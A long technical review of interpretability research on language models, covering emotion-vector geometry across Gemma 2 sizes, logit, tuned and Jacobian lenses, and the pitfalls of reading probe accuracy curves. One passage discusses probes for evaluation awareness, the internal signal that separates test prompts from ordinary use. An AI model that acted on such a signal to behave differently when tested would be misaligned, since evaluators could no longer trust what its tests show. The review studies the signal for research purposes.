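Greater scale doesn't seem to make the emotions easier to tell apart. Hollowell assigned each held-out story to whichever of the 171 emotions had the nearest average vector. Between 2B and 27B, accuracy rose by 1.1 percentage points in the base models and fell by 0.3 in the tuned ones. Less scatter should have improved accuracy, so there is also little evidence that larger models refine the representations in this way. Hollowell cites work by Zhang and Zhong in which trained probes did separate emotions better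 in larger Qwen3 and Llama 3 models, but that work used only six emotions and a neutral class.

Larger models seem to concentrate arousal in one component rather than represent more of it. The second and third components together capture arousal about equally well in all six models, with a multiple correlation of 0.725–0.750. In the base models, arousal's correlation with a single component rises with size from 0.499 to 0.668, but reading the 2B model at layer 18 instead of layer 17 raises its correlation to 0.656 and removes nearly all of the difference. Two-thirds of the 2B model's 26 layers is 17.33, so the choice between these layers depends on rounding.

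The leading component's share could have a similar problem. In the base 27B model, it falls from 43% at layer 10 to about 27% near layer 31, then rises to about 42% at the last layer. This range is more than three times the difference between the 2B and 27B models. The 27B figure is steady over neighbouring layers, but comparing every model over a band of layers would be safer than comparing them at a single relative depth.

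### Where the arrangement settles

To find the layer at which each model's geometry settles, Hollowell compared the table at every layer with the table at the main layer. The geometry counts as settled at the first layer where the cosine between the two tables reaches 0.97 and stays there for three layers.

| Model | Number of layers | Settling layer | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, base and tuned | 26 | 7 | 0.27 |
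| 9B base | 42 | 9 | 0.21 |
| 9B tuned | 42 | 10 | 0.24 |
| 27B, base and tuned | 46 | 23 | 0.50 |

With thresholds from 0.95 to 0.98, the settling layer moved by at most one layer in the 27B models and stayed between a seventh and about a third of the way through the smaller models.

The 9B models have 16 more layers than the 2B models, but their arrangement of emotions settles only two or three layers later. Most of the extra layers therefore come after the emotions have nearly reached their arrangement at the main layer. These layers may refine representations or do work unrelated to emotions, but they do not seem to rearrange this set of emotions much. The 27B models have only four more layers than the 9B models, yet their arrangement settles 13 or 14 layers later, a delay that the number of layers explains poorly.

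The agreement between model sizes at two-thirds depth probably weakens at one-third depth, where the smaller models have nearly finished arranging the emotions and the 27B models have not. The larger models therefore probably don't have the same geometry as the smaller ones at every relative depth.

*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* gives more detail on the base 27B model. The third column below shows how many of an emotion's ten nearest neighbours at layer 31 are also among its ten nearest at the other layers.

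| Layers | Agreement with layer 31 | Neighbours shared, out of 10 | Leading component's share | Correlation with valence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding table | 0.882 | – | 23.1% | 0.479 |
| 0–11 | 0.887 | 6.9 | 29.1% | 0.465 |
| 12–21 | 0.898 | 7.1 | 35.2% | 0.476 |
| 22–26 | 0.978 | 8.8 | 29.1% | 0.685 |
| 27–34 | 0.999 | 9.8 | 27.1% | 0.735 |
| 35–40 | 0.998 | 9.6 | 27.5% | 0.735 |
| 41–45 | 0.949 | 8.5 | 31.9% | 0.648 |

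An agreement of 0.887 leaves 21% of the squared entries unexplained, by the calculation used for the similarity tables. Between any two of the models at their main layers, the figure is less than 2%. For these concepts, the geometry changes far more across the layers of the 27B model than between models of different sizes.

The early layers change how the emotions are arranged, but don't bring them much closer to the later arrangement. The leading component's share rises from 23.1% in the embedding table to 43% at layer 10. Hollowell interprets the nearly constant scores up to layer 21 as a sign that the early layers preserve the embedding table's structure, but two arrangements can differ from layer 31's by the same amount and still differ from each other.

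Arousal stabilizes even later. Its correlation with the second component changes sign from layer to layer before layer 27, then stays positive, reaching 0.67 at layer 31 and 0.74 at layer 38. Overall agreement between tables can therefore be high before one of the main axes is stable.

### When emotion words become readable

Hollowell used the logit lens to test when an emotion vector points toward its own word. For each of the 140 emotions whose names are single tokens, the lens ranks the name among the 256,000 tokens in the vocabulary. By chance, the rank would be near 128,000. Hollowell calls the words readable once their median rank falls below 10,000, or roughly the top 4%.

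In the four smaller models, the words were readable from layer 0, with median ranks of about 3,700–5,100. In the two 27B models, the median rank began near chance and was still about 25,500–26,000 at layer 21. By layer 23 it had fallen to about 6,300 in the base model and 3,700 in the tuned one. The words became readable at the layer where the geometry settled, halfway through the network.

The result is fairly robust within this method. Hollowell repeated the cleaning step with 500 different samples of the neutral dialogues, and the words always became readable at layer 23 in the 27B models and layer 0 in the others. Random directions scored near chance at every size, so the smaller models' narrower streams don't explain their early readability. Without cleaning, however, the tuned 2B model's median at layer 0 rose to 14,800, above the cutoff.

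It is less clear whether the two events at layer 23 are connected, because their coincidence depends on a loose definition of readability. A word ranked 10,000th is far from one the model would predict. With a cutoff of 1,000, the 27B models' words become readable at layer 29, six layers after the geometry settles, and with a cutoff of 100, at layer 34. The median also combines words for positive emotions, which cross the 10,000 line at layer 21 or 22, with words for negative ones, which cross it at layer 23.

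Between layers 29 and 34 of the base model, the median rank falls from below 1,000 to below 100, while the similarity table stays almost the same. Rotating the whole set of emotion vectors toward the directions the output matrix uses would have this effect, so readability can change sharply without a change in geometry.

Before layer 23, the model may represent the words in directions that the output matrix doesn't map to their tokens, or it may not represent them yet. The lens could also be lowering the scores, because it applies the final normalization, which multiplies some of Gemma 2 27B's coordinates by as much as 82. This normalization is designed for complete stream vectors, not for differences between averages, and applying it to the "guilty" vector at layer 31 removed "guilt" from the five highest-ranked tokens. The mismatch affects every model, but it might be worse in the 27B models,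 which have one coordinate with unusually large activations. Normalization alone can't explain the poor early scores, because the 27B models' words were still at chance or worse at layer 0 without it.

### The last layers of the base 27B model

The geometry of the base 27B model changes again near the output. The similarity tables for layers 42 and 43 have a correlation of 0.997, but the correlation drops to 0.909 between layers 43 and 44, then rises to 0.980 between layers 44 and 45. The leading component's correlation with valence falls by 0.24 from layer 43 to layer 45. Hollowell extracted the vectors twice more, with different random samples, and found the same shift.

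An average over late layers can mislead when one layer behaves so differently from the rest. Hollowell measured how closely the tables from seven layers in the second half of each model agreed. The base 27B model scored 0.949, or 0.994 without layer 45, and the other five models scored 0.992–0.993.

The smaller models show no comparable shift, and the tuned 27B model has a much milder one. The base and tuned versions have the same size and number of layers, so neither size nor depth can explain the difference between them. Training must have produced the shift or removed most of it, though Hollowell doesn't know why. The shift also changes the angles between emotions, so it can't be the pure refinement one might expect in the last layers.

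### Distillation, size and depth

Hollowell notes that Google distilled the 2B and 9B models but not the 27B model. Distillation directly shows a smaller model which words a larger model treats as interchangeable, which could affect when the smaller model's layers form an arrangement of emotions.

The main differences in timing match the training method. Both distilled sizes settle early and have readable emotion words from layer 0, while the 27B model, which was trained from scratch, settles halfway through and has unreadable words until then. Size could also explain this split if the change occurs somewhere between 9 and 27 billion parameters, and three sizes aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. Depth alone fits less well because the 27B model has only a few more layers than the 9B.

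Distillation is a less convincing explanation for the other findings. The leading component's share already falls between the two distilled sizes, by 1.8 points in the base models and 2.7 in the tuned ones. The valence and arousal axes matched most closely between the tuned 9B and tuned 27B models. Google distilled only one of these, so close agreement evidently doesn't require both models to be distilled. However, all the models share a tokenizer and a developer, and Hollowell did not fit maps to any other family.

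### Do the models use this geometry?

The Gemma studies only observe activations. They don't test whether the models use the emotion vectors when they write, or whether the larger models' slightly different arrangement affects their behavior.

Sofroniew and colleagues found causal evidence that emotion vectors affect Claude Sonnet 4.5's preferences. They asked the model to choose between pairs of activities and gave each activity an Elo score, a rating based on how often it was chosen. They then steered the model by adding an emotion vector to the residual stream in the middle layers while it read about certain activities. The "blissful" vector raised the average score of those activities by 212 points, and the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. Across 35 emotions, the effect of steering had a correlation of 0.85 with how well the vector's ordinary activation had predicted the model's preferences.

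The preference experiment shows that the directions can influence what Claude Sonnet 4.5 chooses, but not that the angles between them matter, since a vector could influence the output whatever its angles to the other 170. The experiment also steered several layers together, so it can't isolate the contribution of any one layer.

*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* proposes adding the emotion vectors from layer 31 to the base 27B model before, during and after layers 22–26, which would come closer to showing which arrangement the model uses. If the vectors affected the text only from those layers onward, the model would probably be using the later arrangement. If they worked equally well in earlier layers, the model could use these directions before its emotion geometry had settled.

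## When the model's prediction settles

A model's prediction, read after every layer, usually approaches the final output and then levels off. The layer where it levels off may not be where the prediction is settled, and later layers may do more than refine it. Many of these readings come from the logit lens, including those that showed the halfway change in Llama 3.1 70B and the late readability of emotion words in Gemma 2 27B.

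The layer at which a model's prediction settles depends heavily on the lens and on the definition of "settled". There is good evidence that later layers replace most early predictions. On multiple-choice questions, the model's choice often appears abruptly, 56–80% of the way through its layers. Neither finding shows whether the layers after the prediction settles leave the geometry unchanged.

### What the logit lens leaves out

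*interpreting GPT*, by nostalgebraist, introduced the logit lens, which worked surprisingly well on the 48-layer GPT-2 even though it ignores everything that later layers add. Early predictions were often wrong but sensible. After "model with 175", for example, one prediction was "million", where the text had "billion". Another passage contained the phrase "when people say plasma" twice. GPT-2 correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the lens ranked the word low until the last few layers. The model must have kept some record of the word before then, in a form that the lens could not detect.

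The output matrix reads the residual stream along fixed directions, but early layers can write their results along other directions. Suppose the matrix reads only the first coordinate, layer 10 writes the evidence for the right token into the second, and layer 30 moves it to the first. The logit lens would show the prediction appearing at layer 30, although the model had already computed it at layer 10.

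Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that the logit lens has serious problems in some models. In GPT-Neo 2.7B, it gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, its top token in more than half the layers was often the input token, which almost never happened in GPT-2.

The lens also systematically favours some tokens over others. Belrose and colleagues averaged its probabilities over many texts and compared the result with the average for the final layer. In most layers of GPT-Neo 2.7B, the KL divergence between the two averages was 4–5 bits. By the same measure, the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, which differ greatly in size, diverge by only 0.0068 bits.

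They identify two causes. The later layers' contributions may average far from zero, in which case the lens omits a constant that the output matrix relies on. The directions in which the stream varies most also drift with depth, partly because a few coordinates have enormous variance. In Pythia 12B, the drift remained after the researchers removed two such coordinates.

### A trained correction for each layer

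The tuned lens adds a correction before the final normalization:

p(l) = softmax(W · Norm(A(l) h(l) + b(l)))

The matrix A(l) translates layer l's directions into those of the final layer, and the vector b(l) supplies the missing constant. Belrose and colleagues train a separate pair for each layer:

1. Start with no correction, so that the tuned lens is identical to the logit lens.
2. Run the model on ordinary text without changing its weights.
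3. Adjust A(l) and b(l) to reduce the KL divergence between the lens output and the model's final probabilities.
4. Repeat for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each.

The tuned lens shifts the curves toward earlier layers. In GPT-Neo 2.7B, plausible guesses appear well before layer 21. In the Pythia models and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, the tuned lens predicted the next token better than the logit lens at every depth and size, and its curves varied less between models. So some of what looks like late computation under the logit lens is a change of coordinates.

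The logit lens may place a prediction too late, but the tuned lens's correction can place it too early, because training rewards any map that matches the final output. Suppose the stream represents Texas at some layer, and in the training texts the final prediction in such cases is often "Austin". A linear map could learn to turn the Texas direction into the Austin direction, and the tuned lens would then show "Austin" before the model had retrieved the capital.

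Belrose and colleagues checked whether the lens relies on the same features as the model. The directions that most affected the lens's output also tended to have a disproportionate effect on the model's output. This is evidence that the model uses those directions, but it doesn't establish that the model has already combined them into a prediction at the layer being examined.

### Frequent words as early guesses

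In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) applied the tuned lens to GPT-2 XL, Pythia 6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B while the models continued passages from Wikipedia. The ten most common tokens make up about a quarter of that text. In Pythia 6.9B, one of them was the top guess more than 75% of the time after the first layer, but only 33% after the last. Across the models, later layers replaced roughly 60–80% of the early top guesses.

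Gupta and colleagues call this pattern "guess-then-refine", though later layers replace most of the early guesses rather than making them more precise.

The frequent words could come from the lens instead of the model. If a lens can't extract anything useful from the stream, its best prediction for each token is that token's average frequency. If "the" is the most common token and makes up 5% of the text, such a lens would rank it first everywhere, with a probability of 5%. The constant b(l) could produce this guess by itself. The logit lens has no such constant, and its early guesses come mostly from outside the thousand most common tokens, although Gupta and colleagues reasonably distrust it at those depths.

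They tested for this problem in two ways. First, they compared each token's average probability under the tuned lens with its average at the final layer, and the two matched. But a lens that always gave the average frequencies would pass this test too. Second, they retrained the lens for Pythia 6.9B after dividing the weight of "the" in the training loss by 1,000, so that it counted about as much as a far rarer token. In the early layers, "the" was still the second most common top guess.

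The second test is better evidence that the stream itself favours frequent words, but it changed the weight of only one word, "the", and a map that raises the scores of other common words might raise its score too. A useful control would be to train the constant without the stream and count how many of the early guesses stay the same. In either case, the tuned lens extracts little from the first layers about the next token beyond how common each word is.

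### Do easier tokens settle earlier?

Determiners such as "the" first reached the top rank around layer 5 in both Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B, while nouns, verbs and adjectives did so around layer 20. Gupta and colleagues conclude that easier tokens need fewer layers. But the lens also predicts determiners by default, so some of them will be right from the start by chance. The researchers found similar results when they recorded the last time each token reached the top. This doesn't remove the problem, because a default guess that happens to be right can stay at the top throughout.

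Their results on facts are harder to explain this way. When Pythia 6.9B correctly gave a three-token answer, such as "New York City", the first token became the model's top prediction around layer 27 on average, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12. The later tokens are easier to predict because the earlier ones are already in the text. Csordás and colleagues found the depth score to be flat across difficulty levels, but that score leaves out the answer's first token, which took the most layers here.

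Gupta and colleagues also found two phases in multiple-choice questions. In the first half of the model, the valid options (A, B, C and D) rose to the top of the ranking. In the second half, their order changed. To test this without a lens, they copied the vector from a question about whether a text was positive or negative into the same layer while the model answered an MMLU question. The model still answered with a letter when they did this in an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they did it in a later one.

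The layer where the answers changed matched the tuned lens's estimate in three of the four models. The exception was Llama 3 8B, apparently because near misses such as "neutral" kept the lens from showing a complete set of valid options. The intervention is therefore better evidence that the two phases exist than that the lens can identify the layers where they occur.

### Top tokens settle in order

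In *Looking Beyond The Top-1*, Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues (2024) asked what the layers do after the top token has stopped changing. They define the settling layer for rank k as the layer after which the same token holds that rank to the end. They applied the logit lens to GPT-2 XL on 60,000 tokens of news articles and found that the first rank settled earliest on average, then the second, and so on up to the fifth. The same order appeared in an image classifier, and up to the third rank in a speech recognition model. They considered only cases in which the top token had settled by 85% of the model's depth, so the results don't cover predictions that settle later.

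They propose that the model performs separate tasks in sequence, first choosing the top token, then the second, and so on. They see the sharp transitions between tasks as evidence against the idea that layers gradually refine a prediction. A simple classifier identified from the stream which of five tasks the model was on with 91% accuracy, compared with 20% by chance.

Much of the order may have a simpler explanation. When the tokens ranked first and second trade places, both ranks change at the same layer. The second rank can also change without affecting the first, when its token trades places with the third. The first rank can change after the second has settled only if a token from below second place jumps straight to first. The top rank is therefore likely to settle early whatever the layers compute. Lioubashevski and colleagues found the same order, up to the fourth rank, in a GPT-2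 XL with random weights. The classifier also worked on that model, with 86% accuracy where chance was 33%.

Their main causal experiment is also less decisive than it looks. They chose two positions in a text where the model predicted the same token but settled on it at different layers, then copied the vector from the early-settling position into the other one. When the vector came from a layer at or after the settling point, the prediction often settled at once. Vectors from earlier layers almost never had this effect. But this result doesn't require a separate signal to move on to the next task. If the later layers treat the copied vector much as they did at its original position, the prediction will settle at the same point as before.

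After the top token settles, later layers still improve the ranking of the alternatives. When GPT-2 XL's top token was wrong, its second choice was right 32% of the time if that choice had settled at least seven layers before the end, and 17% of the time if it settled only at the last layer. Easier contexts could explain part of this gap. Most chatbots sample from several likely tokens, so the order and probabilities of the alternatives affect what they write.

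Lioubashevski and colleagues also used their classifier to decide when to stop computing, a technique called early exit. They stopped GPT-2 XL at the first layer that the classifier assigned to the second task. The model then predicted 40.0% of next words correctly, with a speedup ratio of 1.19. Two existing methods reached at most 35.9% and 37.5%, with smaller speedups.

### A fixed decision layer on exam questions

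*The Hard Decision Layer* (Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) reports that a model's choice on multiple-choice questions appears at nearly the same layer whatever the subject. For 100 questions from each of four datasets, Aravindan and Kejriwal used the logit lens to rank the four answer letters at every layer, ignoring all other tokens. The decision layer is the one where the model's eventual answer makes its largest average jump in rank. The accuracies below are averages over three of the datasets. They exclude SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, because the decision layer moved in two models on that dataset.

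| Model | Decision layer | Relative depth | Accuracy before | Accuracy from the decision layer | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18 of 32 | 0.56 | 26% | 56% | 71% |
| Mistral 7B | 20 of 32 | 0.63 | 38% | 57% | 62% |
| Qwen3 4B | 25 of 36 | 0.69 | 27% | 72% | 73% |
| Granite 3.3 2B | 32 of 40 | 0.80 | 30% | 51% | 62% |

Aravindan and Kejriwal suggest that one could remove the layers after this point without hurting performance on such questions. That fits Qwen, which keeps 98% of its final accuracy, but Llama keeps only 78% and Granite 82%. Actually stopping at this layer might give worse results, because some other token could outrank all four answer letters. Descriptions of the accuracy figures also differ on whether they were measured at the decision layer or averaged from that layer on.

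Even in Qwen, the result depends on how the options are labeled. With letters, accuracy on one dataset was 70% at the decision layer and 72% at the final layer. With roman numerals, it was 57% and 77%, so the later layers added 20 points on the same questions. The decision layer was layer 25 with both kinds of label, and it stayed there when the researchers changed the number of options or fine-tuned the model.

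Even when accuracy is near chance before the decision layer, the model may already represent the content of the right answer and convert it to a letter only at that layer. This would explain why questions on different subjects share one decision layer and why the labels matter so much. A probe for the content of the right answer could test this.

In these four models, the decision layer comes at a smaller fraction of total depth as the parameter count rises. Larger models may settle on a prediction relatively earlier and use more of their depth for refinement, but the four models come from different developers, and Hu and colleagues found no such trend within the Qwen 2.5 family.

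### The settling point depends on the measure

Suppose a model chooses among three tokens. An intermediate layer gives them probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the final layer gives 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The top token has already settled, but the KL divergence of the final distribution from the intermediate one is

0.8 ln(0.8/0.4) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.3) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.3) = 0.33 nats

A nat is the unit of KL divergence computed with natural logarithms. If the final probabilities are accurate, exiting at the intermediate layer would raise the loss by 0.33 nats on average. That is more than five times the 0.06 drop from doubling the depth in the earlier illustration of the scaling formula. A model that sampled from the intermediate distribution would choose one of the two less likely tokens 60% of the time, compared with 20% for the final distribution.

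The two measures can also disagree in the other direction, as the second row shows:

| Intermediate layer | Final layer | Has the top token settled? | Divergence left | Left after the best rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | Yes | 0.33 | 0 |
| 0.50, 0.49, 0.01 | 0.49, 0.50, 0.01 | No | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |
| 0.40, 0.35, 0.25 | 0.80, 0.05, 0.15 | Yes | 0.38 | 0.25 |

The last column tests whether the late layers only sharpen the prediction. It gives the divergence that remains after all the intermediate logits are multiplied by the single factor that brings them closest to the final distribution. In the first row, a factor of about 7.2 removes the whole difference, so the late layers have only sharpened the prediction. This can fairly be called refinement, even though it has a large effect on the loss. In the third row, the late layers have also reversed the order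 of the other two tokens, which sharpening cannot do. A curve of top-token agreement would look the same in both cases.

Even pure sharpening concerns only the prediction, so late layers that do it could still be rearranging a set of concepts.

### Intermediate results in Claude Sonnet 4.5

All these measures assume that an intermediate layer holds an early version of the next token. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, gives evidence that middle layers often hold something else. It introduces the Jacobian lens, which replaces the tuned lens's trained map with an average of the model's own responses:

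J(l) = average of ∂h(final)/∂h(l)

p(l) = softmax(W · Norm(J(l) h(l)))

The derivative measures how a small change to the stream at layer l would change the final stream, at the same position or a later one. The researchers averaged it over 1,000 prompts. The lens therefore ranks the words that the current vector would, on average, make the model more likely to write now or later. This procedure does not optimize the lens to match the final output. When a prompt required intermediate steps that the model did not write out, the researchers found that the tuned lens tended to skip ahead to the output, while the Jacobian lens showed the steps.

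In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to evaluate 3² − 2 silently while it copied a sentence about a painting that "hung crookedly". Partway through the last word, the lens showed "arithmetic" at early layers, then "nine", then "seven". It showed the next piece of "crookedly" only in the final layers. A curve of agreement with the next token would stay low through most of the layers, but the model was doing arithmetic there and may not have been undecided about the next token.

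The researchers number the layers from 0 to 100, as percentages of the model's depth, and divide them into three ranges:

- **Up to about layer 38:** the readings are mostly noise.
- **About layers 38 to 92:** the readings are coherent, and the same concepts tend to persist from one token to the next.
- **After about layer 92:** the readings turn into next-token predictions, and their accuracy rises steeply.

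The similarities among the lens's own word directions also divide the layers into an early block, a long middle block and a short late block. These directions describe how later layers respond to the stream, so the blocks don't directly show a change in how the model arranges its concepts. The researchers sampled only 25 layers, and they note that this makes the boundaries look sharper than they are.

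Next-token accuracy is low in the middle range partly because the lens also counts effects on later tokens. The researchers say their qualitative results hold when they count only the present token. They also acknowledge that the early noise could be a failure of the lens, as it often is with the logit lens.

One of their experiments tested the first boundary without a lens. They replaced a country's name with a blend of two countries' initial vectors, varied the proportions, and measured where the resulting stream lay on the line between the two pure cases. In early layers, its position changed smoothly with the blend. From about layer 38, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched abruptly between them. Pulling ambiguous inputs toward the nearest concept is a form of refinement because it reduces the scatter around each concept. Here it begins in the first half of the model.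 The measurement can't show whether the geometry also changes, because it fixes the two pure countries at 0 and 1 in every layer.

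## When a probe's accuracy levels off, and what that shows about where computation happens

When a probe's accuracy rises over a model's early layers and then levels off, the curve is direct evidence only of whether the property is readable at each layer, for the chosen type of probe and token position. It does not directly show whether the model computes the property at the layer where the curve flattens, or whether the model uses it.

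Interventions can show that a model uses the information a probe reads, as they did in a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama. Showing where the model computed that information is much harder. The layer with the highest probe score is a poor guide because, when scores are nearly equal across layers, noise can move the peak across most of the network.

### Readable, computed and used

Layers can't add information about the prompt, because the prompt's tokens determine everything the model computes from them. They can only move information between positions and change its form. Saying that a property is "present at layer 20" therefore means that a particular kind of probe can read it there.

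Suppose a story has two characters, and the residual stream has one coordinate for each character's language, +1 for French and −1 for German. A linear probe on these two coordinates can correctly classify at most three of the four combinations as same language or different languages. If layer 20 multiplies the two coordinates and writes the product into a third, the probe reaches 100% accuracy from that layer on, and the jump in accuracy reflects a real computation at layer 20.

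The same jump in accuracy would appear if layer 20 did no comparing and its attention sublayer only copied the third coordinate from another token, where layer 8 had written it. If the probe were a small neural network, its accuracy would not jump, because the probe could multiply the two original coordinates itself. In all of these cases, later layers might not use the third coordinate.

Most researchers prefer linear probes. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) gives the usual reason, which is that a nonlinear classifier could succeed by learning a complex boundary that matches no direction in the residual stream. But a linear probe can miss information that isn't encoded linearly, so a low score doesn't prove that the information is absent.

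### A 70B model that asks a question instead of answering

*From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026) tested Llama 3.3 70B on 100 requests that conflict mildly with common values, such as a request to draft a message with an unkind premise. The model asked a clarifying question in 42 cases and usually complied in the other 58. A probe had to predict whether the model would ask a clarifying question, using the residual stream at the last token of the prompt.

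The score is balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, so guessing gives 0.5. It was 0.63 at layer 0, 0.74 at layer 20, and between 0.83 and 0.87 from layer 36 to layer 76. With 100 examples, each figure has a standard error of about 0.04, so the variation across layers 36 to 76 means little.

A probe with 8,192 inputs can fit any labelling of 100 examples perfectly, so Jalal-Kamali scored it only on prompts outside its training set. Jalal-Kamali also repeated the whole procedure 200 times per layer with shuffled labels. The score with the real labels was higher than every score with shuffled labels from layer 16 onward.

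Shuffling controls for chance, but the probe could still be detecting something about the prompt instead of the model's coming response. Some requests are more ambiguous than others, and any competent model should represent that. Jalal-Kamali therefore used the 70B model's labels to train the same kind of probe on the activations of Llama 3.2 1B, a small model that had never produced these responses. This probe reached 0.72.

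The comparison subtracts the accuracy that a small model's representations of the prompts can also achieve in predicting the large model's behavior, leaving about 14 points on the plateau. Those points could reflect a decision forming in the 70B model or just a better representation of the same prompts, as Jalal-Kamali acknowledges. Another large model that responds differently to these requests would be a stricter control. At layer 20, the 70B model scores only two points higher than the small one, so up to that layer the probe may be detecting only ambiguity in the prompts.

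To find out whether the model uses this information, Jalal-Kamali took the difference between the average activations of the two classes at layer 40, using half of the prompts, and added multiples of that direction to the stream at layer 40 while the model answered the other half:

| Strength of the push | −12 | −6 | −3 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses that ask for clarification | 0% | 4% | 16% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 86% |

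The typical stream vector at that layer has a length of 12.1, about the same as the strongest pushes. But pushes a quarter as long were enough to change the rate, and the responses stayed fluent throughout.

Jalal-Kamali also removed the direction v by replacing h with h − (h · v)v at all 80 layers. Clarifying questions fell from 21 of 50 to 9 of 50, and from 23 to 5 with the two halves of the prompts exchanged. Removing a random direction instead left the counts at 19 and 23.

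This is good evidence that the direction affects what the model does, but it doesn't show where the computation happens. Steering at layer 40 shows that the layers above can act on the direction, and removing it at every layer can't distinguish one layer from another. The plateau's start at layer 36 doesn't locate the computation either, because the probe reads only the last token of the prompt. In a chat prompt, that is usually the same formatting token, so any information about the request that the probe finds there arrived through attention. The rise in accuracy from layer 20 to layer 36 could mean that those layers compute the decision, or that attention brings in something earlier layers had computed at other tokens.

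### The best layer in small and large models

If scale changes where a model computes a property, the best layer for a probe might move. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, reports such a shift for evaluation awareness, here meaning information that distinguishes a test prompt from one in ordinary use. The probes are scored by AUROC, the chance that a random example of one class scores higher than a random example of the other, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

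| Model | Relative depth of the peak | AUROC at the peak | Accuracy when asked directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.33 | 0.711 | 56.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.96 | 0.791 | 49.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.97 | 0.792 | 47.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.56 | 0.690 | 59.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.02 | 0.754 | 61.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.03 | 0.730 | 58.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.89 | 0.756 | 77.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.98 | 0.660 | 61.0% |
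| Gemma 2 27B | 0.30 | 0.586 | 50.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.38 | 0.873 | 50.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.43 | 0.694 | 51.5% |

In Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2, probe accuracy peaks late in most of the small models and early in the largest ones, but the smallest Qwen model peaks before the middle, as do both Llama models. The number of layers can't explain the whole pattern, since the 1.5B and 7B Qwen models both have 28 layers but peak at relative depths of 0.96 and 0.56. In Gemma 2, the split between late and early peaks again coincides with which models Google distilled.

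Manek cautiously suggests that large models may represent evaluation as an abstract property of the whole prompt that is accessible from early layers. The earliest peaks fit this poorly. Manek counts layers from 1 and reads the residual stream as it enters each one, so a peak at a relative depth of 0.02 in a 48-layer model is at the input to the first layer, before any layer has run. In the 32B model, the peak comes after only one layer has run.

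Manek computed each probe direction as the difference between average activations at an answer token such as "A" or "B", using 203 pairs of prompts. Before any layer has run, the vector at that token depends only on which answer it is, so a direction computed at that point can't contain information about evaluation. It still separated the test prompts in the 14B model with an AUROC of 0.754. If the reported depths follow the stated convention, the most likely explanation is that the two kinds of prompt use different words, whose vectors happen to differ along this direction.

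### How noise can move a peak

Manek reports only the peaks, without error bars. A peak can be informative if the curve has a clear maximum, but many curves are nearly flat. In a hypothetical 40-layer model evaluated on two test sets of 400 examples each, an accuracy of 90% on either set has a standard error of 1.5 points.

| Layer | True accuracy | First test set | Second test set |
|---|---|---|---|
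| 4 | 80.0% | 80.5% | 79.0% |
| 12 | 90.0% | **92.0%** | 89.0% |
| 20 | 90.5% | 90.0% | 91.0% |
| 28 | **91.0%** | 91.5% | 90.5% |
| 36 | 90.5% | 89.5% | **92.0%** |

Accuracy peaks at a relative depth of 0.3 on one test set and 0.9 on the other, although the model is the same and no score is off by more than two points. The only robust feature is the rise between layers 4 and 12, which appears on both test sets. Real errors are less independent than these because all the layers share the same test examples, but on a flatter curve, less noise would move the peak just as far.

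The layer where a probe performs best can change with the data split. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) selected the best layer on 50 splits of the data. Layer 30 was best on 16 of them, layer 29 on 13 and layer 33 on 8. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), the layers within one standard deviation of the peak spanned nearly the whole network for one of five properties.

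One remedy is to report the first layer whose accuracy is close to the maximum. *Refit the Probe* (2026) uses the first layer within half a point of the maximum. In the invented example, this rule would still give layer 12 on one test set and layer 36 on the other, so the tolerance has to be as large as the noise. A tolerance of three points, or two standard errors, gives layer 12 on both.

Noise also inflates peak accuracy, especially in deeper models, because they have more layers to choose from. If the errors were independent, with a standard error of 1.5 points, the measured accuracy of the best of 12 equally good layers would be about 2.4 points too high on average, and that of the best of 48 about 3.3 points too high. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) avoids this by probing 12 layers in every model and choosing the layer on different examples from those used for scoring.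 Taking the peak instead would have overstated accuracy by 0.1 to 1.9 points.

### What a ceiling hides

A probe can be equally accurate at two layers, or at two points in training, even if one representation separates the classes better. Suppose the centers of two classes lie 3 units either side of the probe's boundary, with a standard deviation of 1. The probe gets 0.13% of examples wrong. If the centers lie 6 units from the boundary instead, it gets almost none wrong. On 100 test examples, the probe usually scores 100% in both cases.

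Adding noise to the activations can expose the difference. With random noise of standard deviation 3, the errors rise to 17% in the first case and only 3% in the second. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) applied this idea to 37 checkpoints from early in the training of OLMo 2 1B, an open 16-layer model. The probes distinguished sentences such as "She betrayed the woman" from "She greeted the woman". Their average accuracy was 94% after 4,000 training steps and 95% after 36,000, but the noise needed to bring accuracy below 60% fell from 18.3 to 4.7 over the same period.

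Reblitz-Richardson found that the size of the activations accounted for most of the large apparent increase in fragility while accuracy stayed constant. When the noise was scaled to each layer's activations, the tolerance changed only from 13.8 to 15.0. The invented example shows why size matters. Doubling everything, so that the classes are 6 units from the boundary with a scatter of 2, reduces the errors under the same noise from 17% to 5%, although neither the geometry nor the relative scatter has changed.

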